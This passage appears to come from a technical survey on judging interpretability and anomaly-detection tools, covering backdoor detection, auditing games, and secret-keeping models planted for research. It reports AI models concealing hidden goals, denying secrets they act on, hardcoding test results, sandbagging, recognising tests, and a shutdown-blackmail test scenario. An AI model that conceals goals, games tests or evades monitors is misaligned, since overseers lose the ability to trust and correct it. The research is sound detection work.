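A more recent method asks whether the trusted set can account for the model's behaviour on a new input. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, adapted it from influence functions, which statisticians use to estimate how much a training example affects a model. It works as follows:

1. Record the model's own answer to every trusted input and every test input.
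2. Change the model's parameters slightly at random, without straying far from their trained values.
3. Measure the loss on every input, which rises as the recorded answer becomes less probable.
4. Repeat the last two steps, typically 1,000 times or more.
5. For each test input, correlate its losses with those of each trusted input, and average the correlations.

If $T$ is the trusted set, $w$ the changing parameters and $\ell$ the loss, the score of an input $x$ is

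$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z \in T} \mathrm{Corr}_w\left(\ell(z; w),\, \ell(x; w)\right).$$

A low score signals an anomaly. Suppose four random changes alter the loss on a trusted input by 1, −1, 2 and −2. If they alter the loss on a test input by 2, −2, 3 and −3, the correlation is 0.99, which suggests the two inputs depend on the same parameters. If they instead alter the loss on the test input by 3, 3, −3 and −3, the correlation is 0.

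Keenan and colleagues also argue that anomalies should stand out. A hidden mechanism that shared sensitive parameters with normal behaviour would tend to damage that behaviour, and people would notice. A mechanism that stays hidden should therefore depend mostly on changes to parameters that barely affect behaviour on normal inputs. They confirmed this in a tiny image classifier with a planted backdoor, but say larger models may differ.

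On backdoored image classifiers, the best version of the method that judges inputs one at a time had an average Defense Effectiveness Rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the best earlier defence. The simplest version, which averages correlations as above, scored 0.89. The rating adds the reduction in the attack's success rate to 1, subtracts the loss of accuracy on clean images, and halves the result, so it is not an AUROC. A defence that lowered the attack's success rate by 90 percentage points and accuracy by 4 would score 0.93, and one that did nothing would score 0.5.

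To compute the rating, the researchers needed a threshold below which a score counts as an anomaly. For their own method and the other detectors that screen inputs, they used labels to choose the threshold that gave the best rating. They suggest that in practice one could set it so that 5% of trusted inputs trigger false alarms.

On language models with backdoors, functional attribution's AUROCs ranged from 0.982 to 1.000. In the test that was hardest for other detectors, the model misbehaved whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554 on this test, and functional attribution scored 0.982. Functional attribution doesn't read activations, and it still worked in a test where researchers had trained the model to disguise its anomalies from detectors that do.

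As in the quirky experiments, the language-model scores cover only inputs on which the model behaved as planned. At one early stage of training, the trigger worked on 48% of the inputs that contained it, and the researchers excluded the rest. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on a 2-billion-parameter model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors based on activations.

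Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on a quirky model. A version that compares all the test inputs with one another separated Bob's prompts from Alice's perfectly. But they used the original two names, the addition task, and test questions no harder than the trusted ones. Simple detectors could already get perfect scores on addition, even with many names and harder questions. It would be more useful to test the method on Llama with the city population task, where the other detectors failed.

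### What the trusted set assumes

Every detector in this section needs someone to say which examples are normal. Keenan and colleagues write that people must trust the mechanisms behind the trusted examples as well as the outputs. Outputs are much easier to check, but a person who checked only the answers would accept Bob's examples into the trusted set whenever his rule happened to give the right answer.

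The researchers avoided this because they had planted the quirk and could select prompts by name. Roger and colleagues also relied on already knowing the correct answers. For their dataset of programs, the trusted set consists of functions of at most four lines, and they removed any that were incorrect but passed some of their tests. In a real project, someone would have to find those functions.

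A few mistakes in the trusted set may be tolerable. Keenan and colleagues found that when images with the backdoor's trigger made up 5% of an image classifier's trusted set, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. But the rest of the set was normal. If a model behaved well throughout training for the sake of a hidden goal, that goal could explain its behavior on every trusted example.

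The software company could run into the problem without any deception. Suppose it builds a trusted set from old patches that the model called "safe" and experts later confirmed were safe. If the model called many of them safe because a senior engineer had written them, the detector would learn to treat that reasoning as normal. It would then have no basis for flagging the model's approval of a dangerous patch by the same engineer. To exclude such examples, the company would have to know why the model gave each answer, which is what the detector was meant to reveal.

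## Models trained to hide something

The quirky models followed their faulty rule openly, and the researchers who tested detectors on them knew the rule. An auditing game is a harder test in which one team gives a model a secret or a hidden goal and another team has to find it without knowing what to look for.

### A hidden goal and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. To plant the goal, they first trained a model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also began to exploit errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models. Finally, they trained it to conceal this goal.

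Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found its hidden goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searched the training data, and tried to trick the model into revealing the goal.

These methods worked together, since an auditor who finds a latent active on a strange answer can look for training documents that also activate it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which reuses the game to test a newer tool, explains that the earlier interpretability tools had helped auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data. The game therefore doesn't show how well SAEs would have done without that data. In a real case the data might not help, because the documents responsible could be very rare or not exist.

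### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared tools more systematically on three families of models:

- Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. The word doesn't appear in their training data either.
- Another family follows instructions written in Base64, a standard way to encode text, without revealing what they are.
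- The last family answers as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. For example, it recommends a woman's daily intake of iron.

The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. They gave the gender models questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. The models did about as well as an ordinary model that had been told the gender. This check doesn't require the model to reveal its secret, because the secret affects how it answers other questions.

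The auditor was a smaller language model that had been told what kind of secret to look for. It got one guess, or five for the encoded instruction. The table shows the auditor's success when someone directly asked the model with the secret to reveal it, which that model usually refused to do. The figures are percentages of correct guesses, except for the encoded instruction, where another model scored the closest guess from 0 to 100.

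| What the auditor receives | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question and reply | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Words closest to the activation | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Descriptions of SAE latents | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Prefilled reply | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| Prefilled user message | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The logit lens treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one and lists the words the model would then predict. The last two methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. Prefilling starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. The other method has the model complete a message from the user, where its training to keep secrets may not apply.

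Every method did badly on the secret word. Tools that look inside the model have little to find, because the model can refuse without representing the word. Prefilled messages also did badly, because training had strongly suppressed the English word itself. When the model was giving hints, the auditor guessed correctly 42% of the time from the hints alone and 84% with the logit lens. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues applied the lens to the original model on the same text, and the auditor's success rate fell to 19%, so the improvement must have come from what the model had learned in training and not from the text of the hints.

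### Fifty-six models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended the approach to 14 behaviours, which include flattering the user, inventing citations, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught Llama 3.3 70B each behaviour from either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing it. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. One trains the model to imitate good refusals, while the other, KTO, also penalises confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

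The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses described the behaviour. This is a lenient test, because some guesses, such as "it flatters the user", are reasonable for almost any chatbot.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
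| Writing user messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent could always chat, and the other rows show the results with an extra tool. The helper is another language model that writes many different prompts, runs them, and returns the results. Without the helper, the agent used the tools poorly. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

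Tools that examine a model's internals helped most with models that were taught from documents and given the weaker training against confession. On these models, five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit overall, although the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs, compared with 1 of 16 with only chat.

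However, that model was one of the 12 Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, which could have helped. Two of the prompting tools also found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

The agent sometimes guessed wrong even with good evidence. In a model that cheats on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE revealed latents for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The benchmark therefore measures the agent as well as the tool, and a better agent might get better results from the same SAE.

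How well prompting works may also depend on what the model hides. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Translating activations into words

Some newer tools describe an activation in ordinary language, so that an auditor doesn't have to interpret a list of latents. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations taken from another copy of the same model. The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. At an early layer, the oracle adds the activation $v$ to its own vector $h$ at the placeholder, after rescaling it to the same length:

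$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracle then answers a question such as "What is the secret word?" It learned to do this from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the hidden instructions behind a conversation, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activations. None of the training activations came from a model with a planted secret.

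On the Taboo models, the oracle gave the correct secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. On encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such tool and 97% for prefilled user messages. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often answers even with little evidence, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty. An auditor who didn't know the Taboo word would need a way to tell which answers, about one in five, were correct.

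An oracle's training needs questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed most of this requirement. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, works like an SAE with a paragraph of English in place of the latents. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the score that training tries to raise. If $z$ is the activation and $\hat z$ the reconstruction, both rescaled to length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, it is

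$$-\mathrm{MSE}(z, \hat z) = -2\left(1 - \cos(z, \hat z)\right).$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 0 and a perpendicular one scores −2. If the cosine is 0.9, the score is −0.2.

Training was unstable when both models started as exact copies of the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the developers therefore first trained them on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. The verbalizer therefore first learns to summarise the input, and only later learns to write whatever helps the reconstructor.

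Anthropic tested NLAs on the model with the hidden goal in a hard version of the auditing game, where the auditor did not have the training data. The auditor found the goal in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs, compared with less than 3% when it had other interpretability tools but no NLA.

The reconstruction check shows that a description carries information about the activation, but not that every statement in the description is true. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as a white jacket that the text never mentioned. Researchers can catch these errors by reading the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

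A description can also score well by copying the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an NLA that receives the activations of 12 consecutive tokens and reconstructs the last activation. Its descriptions contained an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, instead of a description, still explained 64% of the variance. The NLA explained about 80%, so quoting the text could account for most of its score. The paper's other evaluations gave no sign that this was currently a serious problem.

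The reconstruction score may be particularly insensitive to secrets. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* reports that NLAs trained on one model also work on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of explained variance. This suggests that a planted secret changes the activations only slightly, so a description could leave the secret out and still score almost as well.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

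The describing model may also be guessing. If it works out from an activation that the text mentioned the United States, it can say the currency is the dollar without learning anything about what the other model knows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving the describing model the original text instead of the activations.

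The researchers used questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, which earlier researchers had used to show that such methods work. On Llama 3.1 8B, a trained describer given the activations and an ordinary copy of the model given the text both averaged 64%. On Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy averaged 68% and the describer 61%. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then answered the questions from that reconstruction. On most of the questions, this worked about as well as the trained describer.

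To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people, including their favourite foods and countries. They then gave the model a person's name and asked a describer about that person. The describers they tested scored zero on every attribute, even though the model had learned the facts.

They also ran the reverse test, in which the describer had been trained on facts about the invented people and the model it was describing had not. A faithful description would contain none of these facts, but the describer gave the "correct" answers 12% to 45% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so 12% could be chance, but 45% probably isn't.

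Karvonen and colleagues repeated the biography test with real foods and countries randomly assigned to invented people. Activation oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, versus about 5% without training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. They point out that the facts may be hard to extract by any method. In a related dataset, a probe trained with labels was right only 25% of the time.

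Their result on the Taboo models is better evidence that oracles can read what a model has learned. The secret word is in neither the prompt nor the reply, so the oracle can't get it by reconstructing the text, and its general knowledge gives it no reason to guess "gold". *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still cites text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. A planted secret avoids this problem if it never appears in the text.

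### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Planting a secret can also make it unnaturally easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that other researchers might use for tests like these. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

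$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the text, $j$ is the token position, and $N$ is 10,000. Although the texts had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, the average difference could still contain information about it. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the words associated with this difference included "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cakes.

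An agent based on GPT-5 identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models when it had these results and five chances to question the model. Without the results, it succeeded for 39%, even with 50 chances. With the results but no questions, it succeeded for 82%.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced each tuned model's activation along the direction of $\bar\delta$ with the original model's. The tuned models then predicted their training documents less well, but two of the three predicted ordinary text better, as one would expect if overfitting had made them worse at it.

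Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. A goal that emerged from such training might therefore be much harder to find than one planted by narrow fine-tuning.

The main remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts substantially reduced the traces. With equal amounts, the agent no longer did better on average than if it had just named the general subject. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, especially Llama, and Minder and colleagues can't rule out other artefacts.

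Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft, where they trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated conversations. Tools for inspecting the internals of the Taboo models worked unrealistically well. The results in the table come from new models trained on ten times as much unrelated material as material about the secret.

Mixing ordinary chat into the training data can also remove the behaviour researchers want to detect. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which sometimes makes a model misbehave on other subjects too. Half the training data was ordinary chat, and only one model showed the wider misbehaviour. The oracle could usually identify the subject of the bad advice, but there was little wider misbehaviour to detect.

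Comparing a model with its original can reveal a secret even without using the average difference. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, grouped the activations of 21 Taboo models into regions and looked for regions that contained none of the original model's activations on the same text. In 17 of the models, the secret word was among the four words closest to one of these regions, and in 12 it was the closest. But Rumbelow already knew the secret words when identifying the right regions. Someone who didn't would have to choose among all the new regions and their words.

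### Behaviour that nobody planted

Anthropic has also used NLAs on behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped researchers find the training data responsible. This is good evidence that NLAs can be useful, because the researchers could check the data separately from the NLA's description.

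Anthropic's findings about whether Claude knows it is being tested are harder to check. In one safety test, Claude has a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Even when Claude didn't say it suspected a test, NLA descriptions included statements such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In a test of destructive actions during coding, descriptions showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never expressed it. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations with users.

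The low figure for real conversations shows that the tool doesn't report suspicion everywhere. But tests often look artificial, and the verbalizer is a version of Claude that may be able to reconstruct much of the text, so it could be reporting its own judgement that the scenario looks contrived. Researchers could check this with Li and colleagues' control, giving another copy of Claude only the transcripts and asking it to write similar descriptions. If that copy found suspicion in the same transcripts, the NLA results would be weaker evidence about the model under test.

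### Why deception is hard to label

Many people want these tools to find deception above all. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to test for it. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve an outcome. Labelling an example therefore requires knowing what the system believes and wants.

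Suppose the patch-reviewing model approves a dangerous patch. It may not have noticed the danger, or it may have learned a habit of approving patches of that kind. It would be deceiving the company only if it knew about the danger and approved the patch to mislead someone.

Smith and colleagues compare the habit to that of a dog that whines at the door to be let out, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit. They also count giving wrong answers whenever a particular name appears as a habit, which would include the behaviour of the quirky models.

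Researchers often get a model to lie by giving it a role, but this also makes it unclear whether the model means to deceive anyone. In one test for dishonesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and has to decide whether to tell the president about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it may have treated the lie as fiction that deceived nobody. It described its own posture and expression as a novelist would, and when the researchers asked it who was likely to write such prompts, it often suggested AI safety researchers.

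A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They think Gemini had probably accepted the claim, though someone who knew its real identity might label its answer a lie. In the fictional roles, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always worked.

People can often guess what an animal wants and then infer what it believes from what it does, but they usually don't know what a language model wants or believes. Smith and colleagues consider several ways around this and find problems with each. Looking for statements that the model knows to be false still requires knowing its beliefs. Labels based on a model's written reasoning miss any deception that it doesn't write down, and a detector trained on them might only learn to detect talk of deceiving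 people.

Training a model to hold a belief doesn't guarantee that it does, and researchers can't check by asking once they have also trained it to deny the belief. The gender models partly avoid this problem because they act on what they deny knowing. Agents that use software tools can provide similar evidence when their actions contradict their words. But cases that arise without such training tend to have more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in ordinary use at all.

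Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody can test this yet. This matters if a company has to decide whether to stop using a model because a detector raised an alarm.

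## Which checks carry over and which move the problem

Strategic deception and the other targets in these three fields have no labelled examples, so each check relies on an assumption instead. A check carries over to a new field if researchers can test its assumption there; otherwise it only moves the problem. The table gives one main case for each kind of check in each field.

| Check | Interpretability | Anomaly detection | Latent knowledge elicitation |
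|---|---|---|---|
| Planted structure | SynthSAEBench. Assumes that real features are arranged like the planted ones. Testable indirectly, by comparing how SAEs behave on both. | Quirky models. Assumes that real anomalies leave traces like those of a trained-in quirk. Not testable until real cases turn up. | Taboo and gender models. Assumes that models hold other secrets as they hold planted ones. Partly testable, by looking for traces of narrow training. |
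| Causal intervention | Patching in GPT-2's name task. Assumes that the patch acts through the model's normal route. Partly testable, by patching whole components. | Functional attribution. Assumes that normal mechanisms produced all the trusted examples. Testable only by someone who knows why the model gave each answer. | Steering along truth directions. Assumes that the direction encodes truth, not agreement or "yes". Partly testable, by varying the question and the user's opinion. |
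| Stand-in task | SAE probes on 113 datasets. Assumes that people's labels match properties the model uses. Testable by intervention, one label at a time. | MetaOD. Assumes that new outliers resemble those in older datasets. Researchers can compare the data but not the unlabelled outliers. | ICM. Assumes that success on answerable questions extends to unanswerable ones. Testable where the answers arrive later. |
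| Consistency check | Retrained SAEs. Assumes that only the model's own features recur. Partly testable, on untrained networks and planted features. | Agreement between outlier detectors. Assumes that their errors are independent. Partly testable, with four or more detectors. | CCS. Assumes that the consistent property it finds is truth. Testable only where people know the answers. |

### Planted structures reject methods better than they approve them

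Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's lower-bound argument for SAEs also works in the other two fields. If a detector misses a quirk that was spelled out thousands of times in training, it would probably miss a subtler one.

The argument holds only if the planted case is no harder than the real one. The cramped test with 3,200 features and the Taboo models, whose secret word is heavily suppressed, may both be harder.

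A more basic objection is that the planted features assume superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for it. That evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the model's architecture and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If the same is true of language models, a generator that assigns features random directions doesn't resemble them, and a method could fail on SynthSAEBench but work on a real network.

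The essay calls this a working hypothesis. A neuron that is easy to describe isn't necessarily one the model computes with, and latents from untrained transformers also had good descriptions. But it shows that a failure on planted features counts against a method only if the generator has the right general form.

A success depends on many more of the generator's details, as TopK's sensitivity to firing rates showed. A result that held up under every variation of them would deserve more trust, but people can only try the variations they think of.

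A planted test also has to suit the question. The quirky models worked well for elicitation, but in anomaly detection the name in the prompt revealed the answer. Anyone who borrows a planted test from another field should check it again for shortcuts, even if it worked well there.

### Interventions test use, not meaning

An intervention shows what happens when something inside a model changes, so it is a suitable test of whether the model uses a feature. Even without dormant directions, this test can mislead when two parts of the model do the same job. Suppose two attention heads can each supply the name that GPT-2 needs to finish a sentence. Removing either head alone leaves the answer unchanged, so neither seems to matter. If a researcher instead keeps one head and removes the other, the kept head seems to be the whole mechanism, whichever one it is.

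*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, calls this overdetermination. It cites exhaustive studies of toy models in which many incompatible explanations fitted the same behaviour, including in random networks. The paper recommends more targeted interventions. Removing both heads at once would settle the example, but a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to test, and a backup could involve three or more components.

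Intervention carries over less well to the claim that a direction means "true". Changing the question or the user's opinion can rule out some rival meanings, but someone has to think of a separate contrast for each one.

"Abnormal" is even harder to check by intervention, because it compares one input with others. An intervention can help show how the model handled a patch, but only the trusted set determines whether that counts as normal. Functional attribution is a partial counterexample, because changing the model's parameters clearly helped distinguish mechanisms, but the method still depends on the trusted set.

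### Labelled tasks carry over as far as the cases are alike

In outlier detection, researchers tested selectors on time series from a new domain and found that borrowed labels still helped, but less. In latent knowledge elicitation, the similarity between easy and hard questions is harder to define, because the difference in difficulty may matter less than whether people would be confidently wrong about the hard ones.

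The failures that Canavan and colleagues found in their stress tests are more persuasive than most successes, because the unsupervised probes failed even with help from labels. The researchers used the layer on which CCS did best on ordinary maths questions, and they picked each probe's orientation by its AUROC on the labels. Someone whose questions have no known answers could not make either choice this way.

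Labelled examples are a worse check for interpretability, because the model may not use a latent that helps predict a label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. More realistic labelled examples wouldn't remove that mismatch.

Even the narrower question of whether SAEs help with classification has no single answer. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) compares the weak results on 113 datasets with more positive results from other teams. It concludes that they needn't conflict, because the teams used different representations, ways of combining tokens, classifiers and baselines, but it cautions against explaining the gap by any one of these differences. To find out whether an SAE would help with its own patches, a company would have to run the comparison itself, which it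 could do with some labelled patches.

### Agreement needs a reason to mean truth

A consistency check supports a discovery if competing answers would have failed it. The proofs for independent component analysis guarantee that competing answers would fail when the data meet the proofs' assumptions.

For CCS, the theorem shows the opposite. SAEs fall between these two cases, because the results that guarantee a unique dictionary depend on conditions researchers can only partly check. Outlier detectors need independent errors and a reason to think that the property the detectors share is the one that matters.

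A check may be useful even when its assumption fails. In outlier detection, choosing detectors by how well they agreed with one another beat choosing at random, although many of the detectors were variants of one another and probably made similar mistakes. But always using isolation forest did about as well, and nobody could have known without labels that agreement would help on those datasets.

Disagreement between repeated runs is a warning in any field, so this check carries over more easily. Agreement between repeated measurements is less informative because, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* points out, an arbitrary function of a sparse autoencoder's latents would give perfectly repeatable scores.

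### Controls carry over most easily

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the usual analysis. Some brain regions seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about five in every hundred pass by chance.

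*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. A probe on the activations from 300 film-review sentences could still predict sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations in this example. In harder cases, the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network, so researchers need to compare their results with those from a random network.

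A control like this carries over easily because it tests the check, not the discovery. It only requires an object from which the right answer is known to be absent. Researchers can easily make one from a neural network by randomising every weight, resetting a single block, rotating a representation at random, or using a checkpoint from early in training. Each version tests something different. For instance, if a probe works as well on a fully randomised network as on the trained one, the information was probably already in the input.

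Each field can make its own dead salmon:

- In interpretability, it is an SAE trained on a random transformer.
- In anomaly detection, it could be the language model before it learned the quirk. If a detector separates Alice's prompts from Bob's there, it is detecting the names.
- In elicitation, it is the original model without the secret, or a describer that sees only the text.

Controls can also mislead, because the random baseline may not be useless. Randomly chosen latents can affect the output, and the "nearly frozen" decoder had room to learn. A control rules out one explanation for a good score, and researchers have to judge which explanation is most important to rule out.

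Searches for shortcuts have a similar limit. Researchers check how well a trivial rule, such as reading the name or counting full stops, would score. They can do this in any field that has a scored test, but they only find the shortcuts they try. A method that avoids those shortcuts may still have found the wrong property.

### Three views of how to judge interpretability

Researchers disagree about which of these imperfect checks the field should rely on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and had adopted a "pragmatic" approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) want researchers to measure progress on proxy tasks, which have an objective result and stand in for a goal that nobody can yet test directly. They consider a proxy good if success on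 it would change researchers' minds about progress towards the goal.

The team came to this view partly through its work on SAEs. For much of 2024 it judged its SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody knew how to interpret a smaller but nonzero error. The team learned much more when it predicted that SAE probes would generalise better and found that they mostly didn't.

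Their main example of success is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to zero because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. But subtracting a vector might also make a model misbehave by disturbing it in some other way, and Nanda and colleagues describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

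A proxy task is a stand-in task, so it has the same weakness. Nanda and colleagues accept this. In their example, a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark of such statements but miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on the proxy without achieving the goal. They also count any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, including a prediction about what an intervention will do, so their position is broader than "judge by usefulness" suggests.

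David Chanin, who audited SAEBench, thinks the field should fix its benchmarks. SAE designs improve through many small changes, and if the metrics can't detect a small improvement, researchers will build on changes that only looked better by luck. Chanin recommends using more datasets and more reliable probes, and choosing latents reproducibly instead of sampling them at random. The value of these fixes depends on whether better SAEs are worth having, which DeepMind's team came to doubt.

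In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues that a full account of why a safety method works would be more likely to hold for future models, or at least to give warning before the method fails. Gao proposes two demanding tests of progress. The first replaces a feature's activations with those predicted from its written explanation and checks whether the model gets worse. The second checks whether a circuit, the small set of parts said to produce a behaviour, is both necessary and sufficient for that behaviour.

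Every existing method scores zero on the strongest versions of such tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones, on which they have made progress. The 2022 analysis of the name task involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they did this in new models trained to be easy to interpret, not in GPT-2.

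A commenter on Gao's post objected that full understanding is out of reach. To be certain of any answer about a model, a researcher would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it, and no person can hold that much detail in mind. The commenter saw little difference between the pragmatic approach and aiming only for a more robust answer than usual.

A test that every method fails can't yet give false reassurance, but it also gives little guidance on which method to use. DeepMind made the same complaint about reconstruction error. The evidence from SAEs favours proxy tasks, because they changed researchers' minds after reconstruction scores had failed to. Gao's argument is strongest for a model that may be hiding its aims, because that is where a proxy with known answers is hardest to build.

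Practice has moved towards the pragmatic side. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term project of fully explaining neural networks to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing how models think. One reason is that models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real systems.

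These are reasons why Anthropic needs to read its models' internals, but they don't give it a way to check whether a reading is correct. If models write down less of their reasoning, Anthropic will also have less to compare a reading with. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

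### Validity without a reference standard

Psychologists faced a similar problem with qualities such as anxiety. No blood test or expert verdict settles how anxious someone is, so researchers have nothing definitive to compare a questionnaire with. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way round this in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is a quality that people infer and can't observe directly. A theory of the construct should predict how it relates to other qualities and to behaviour, and researchers can trust a measure more as those predictions come true. Cronbach and Meehl called the whole set of relations a nomological network.

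For the software company, the construct might be "the model takes this patch to be dangerous". A measure of it, such as a probe, should satisfy predictions like these:

- Its score rises when someone adds a flaw to a patch and falls when they fix it.
- Its score stays the same when only the author's name or the user's opinion changes.
- A tool that works differently, such as a natural language autoencoder, gives similar readings.
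- The probe doesn't behave the same way on an untrained copy of the model.
- Pushing the activation towards "dangerous" makes the model more likely to advise against release.

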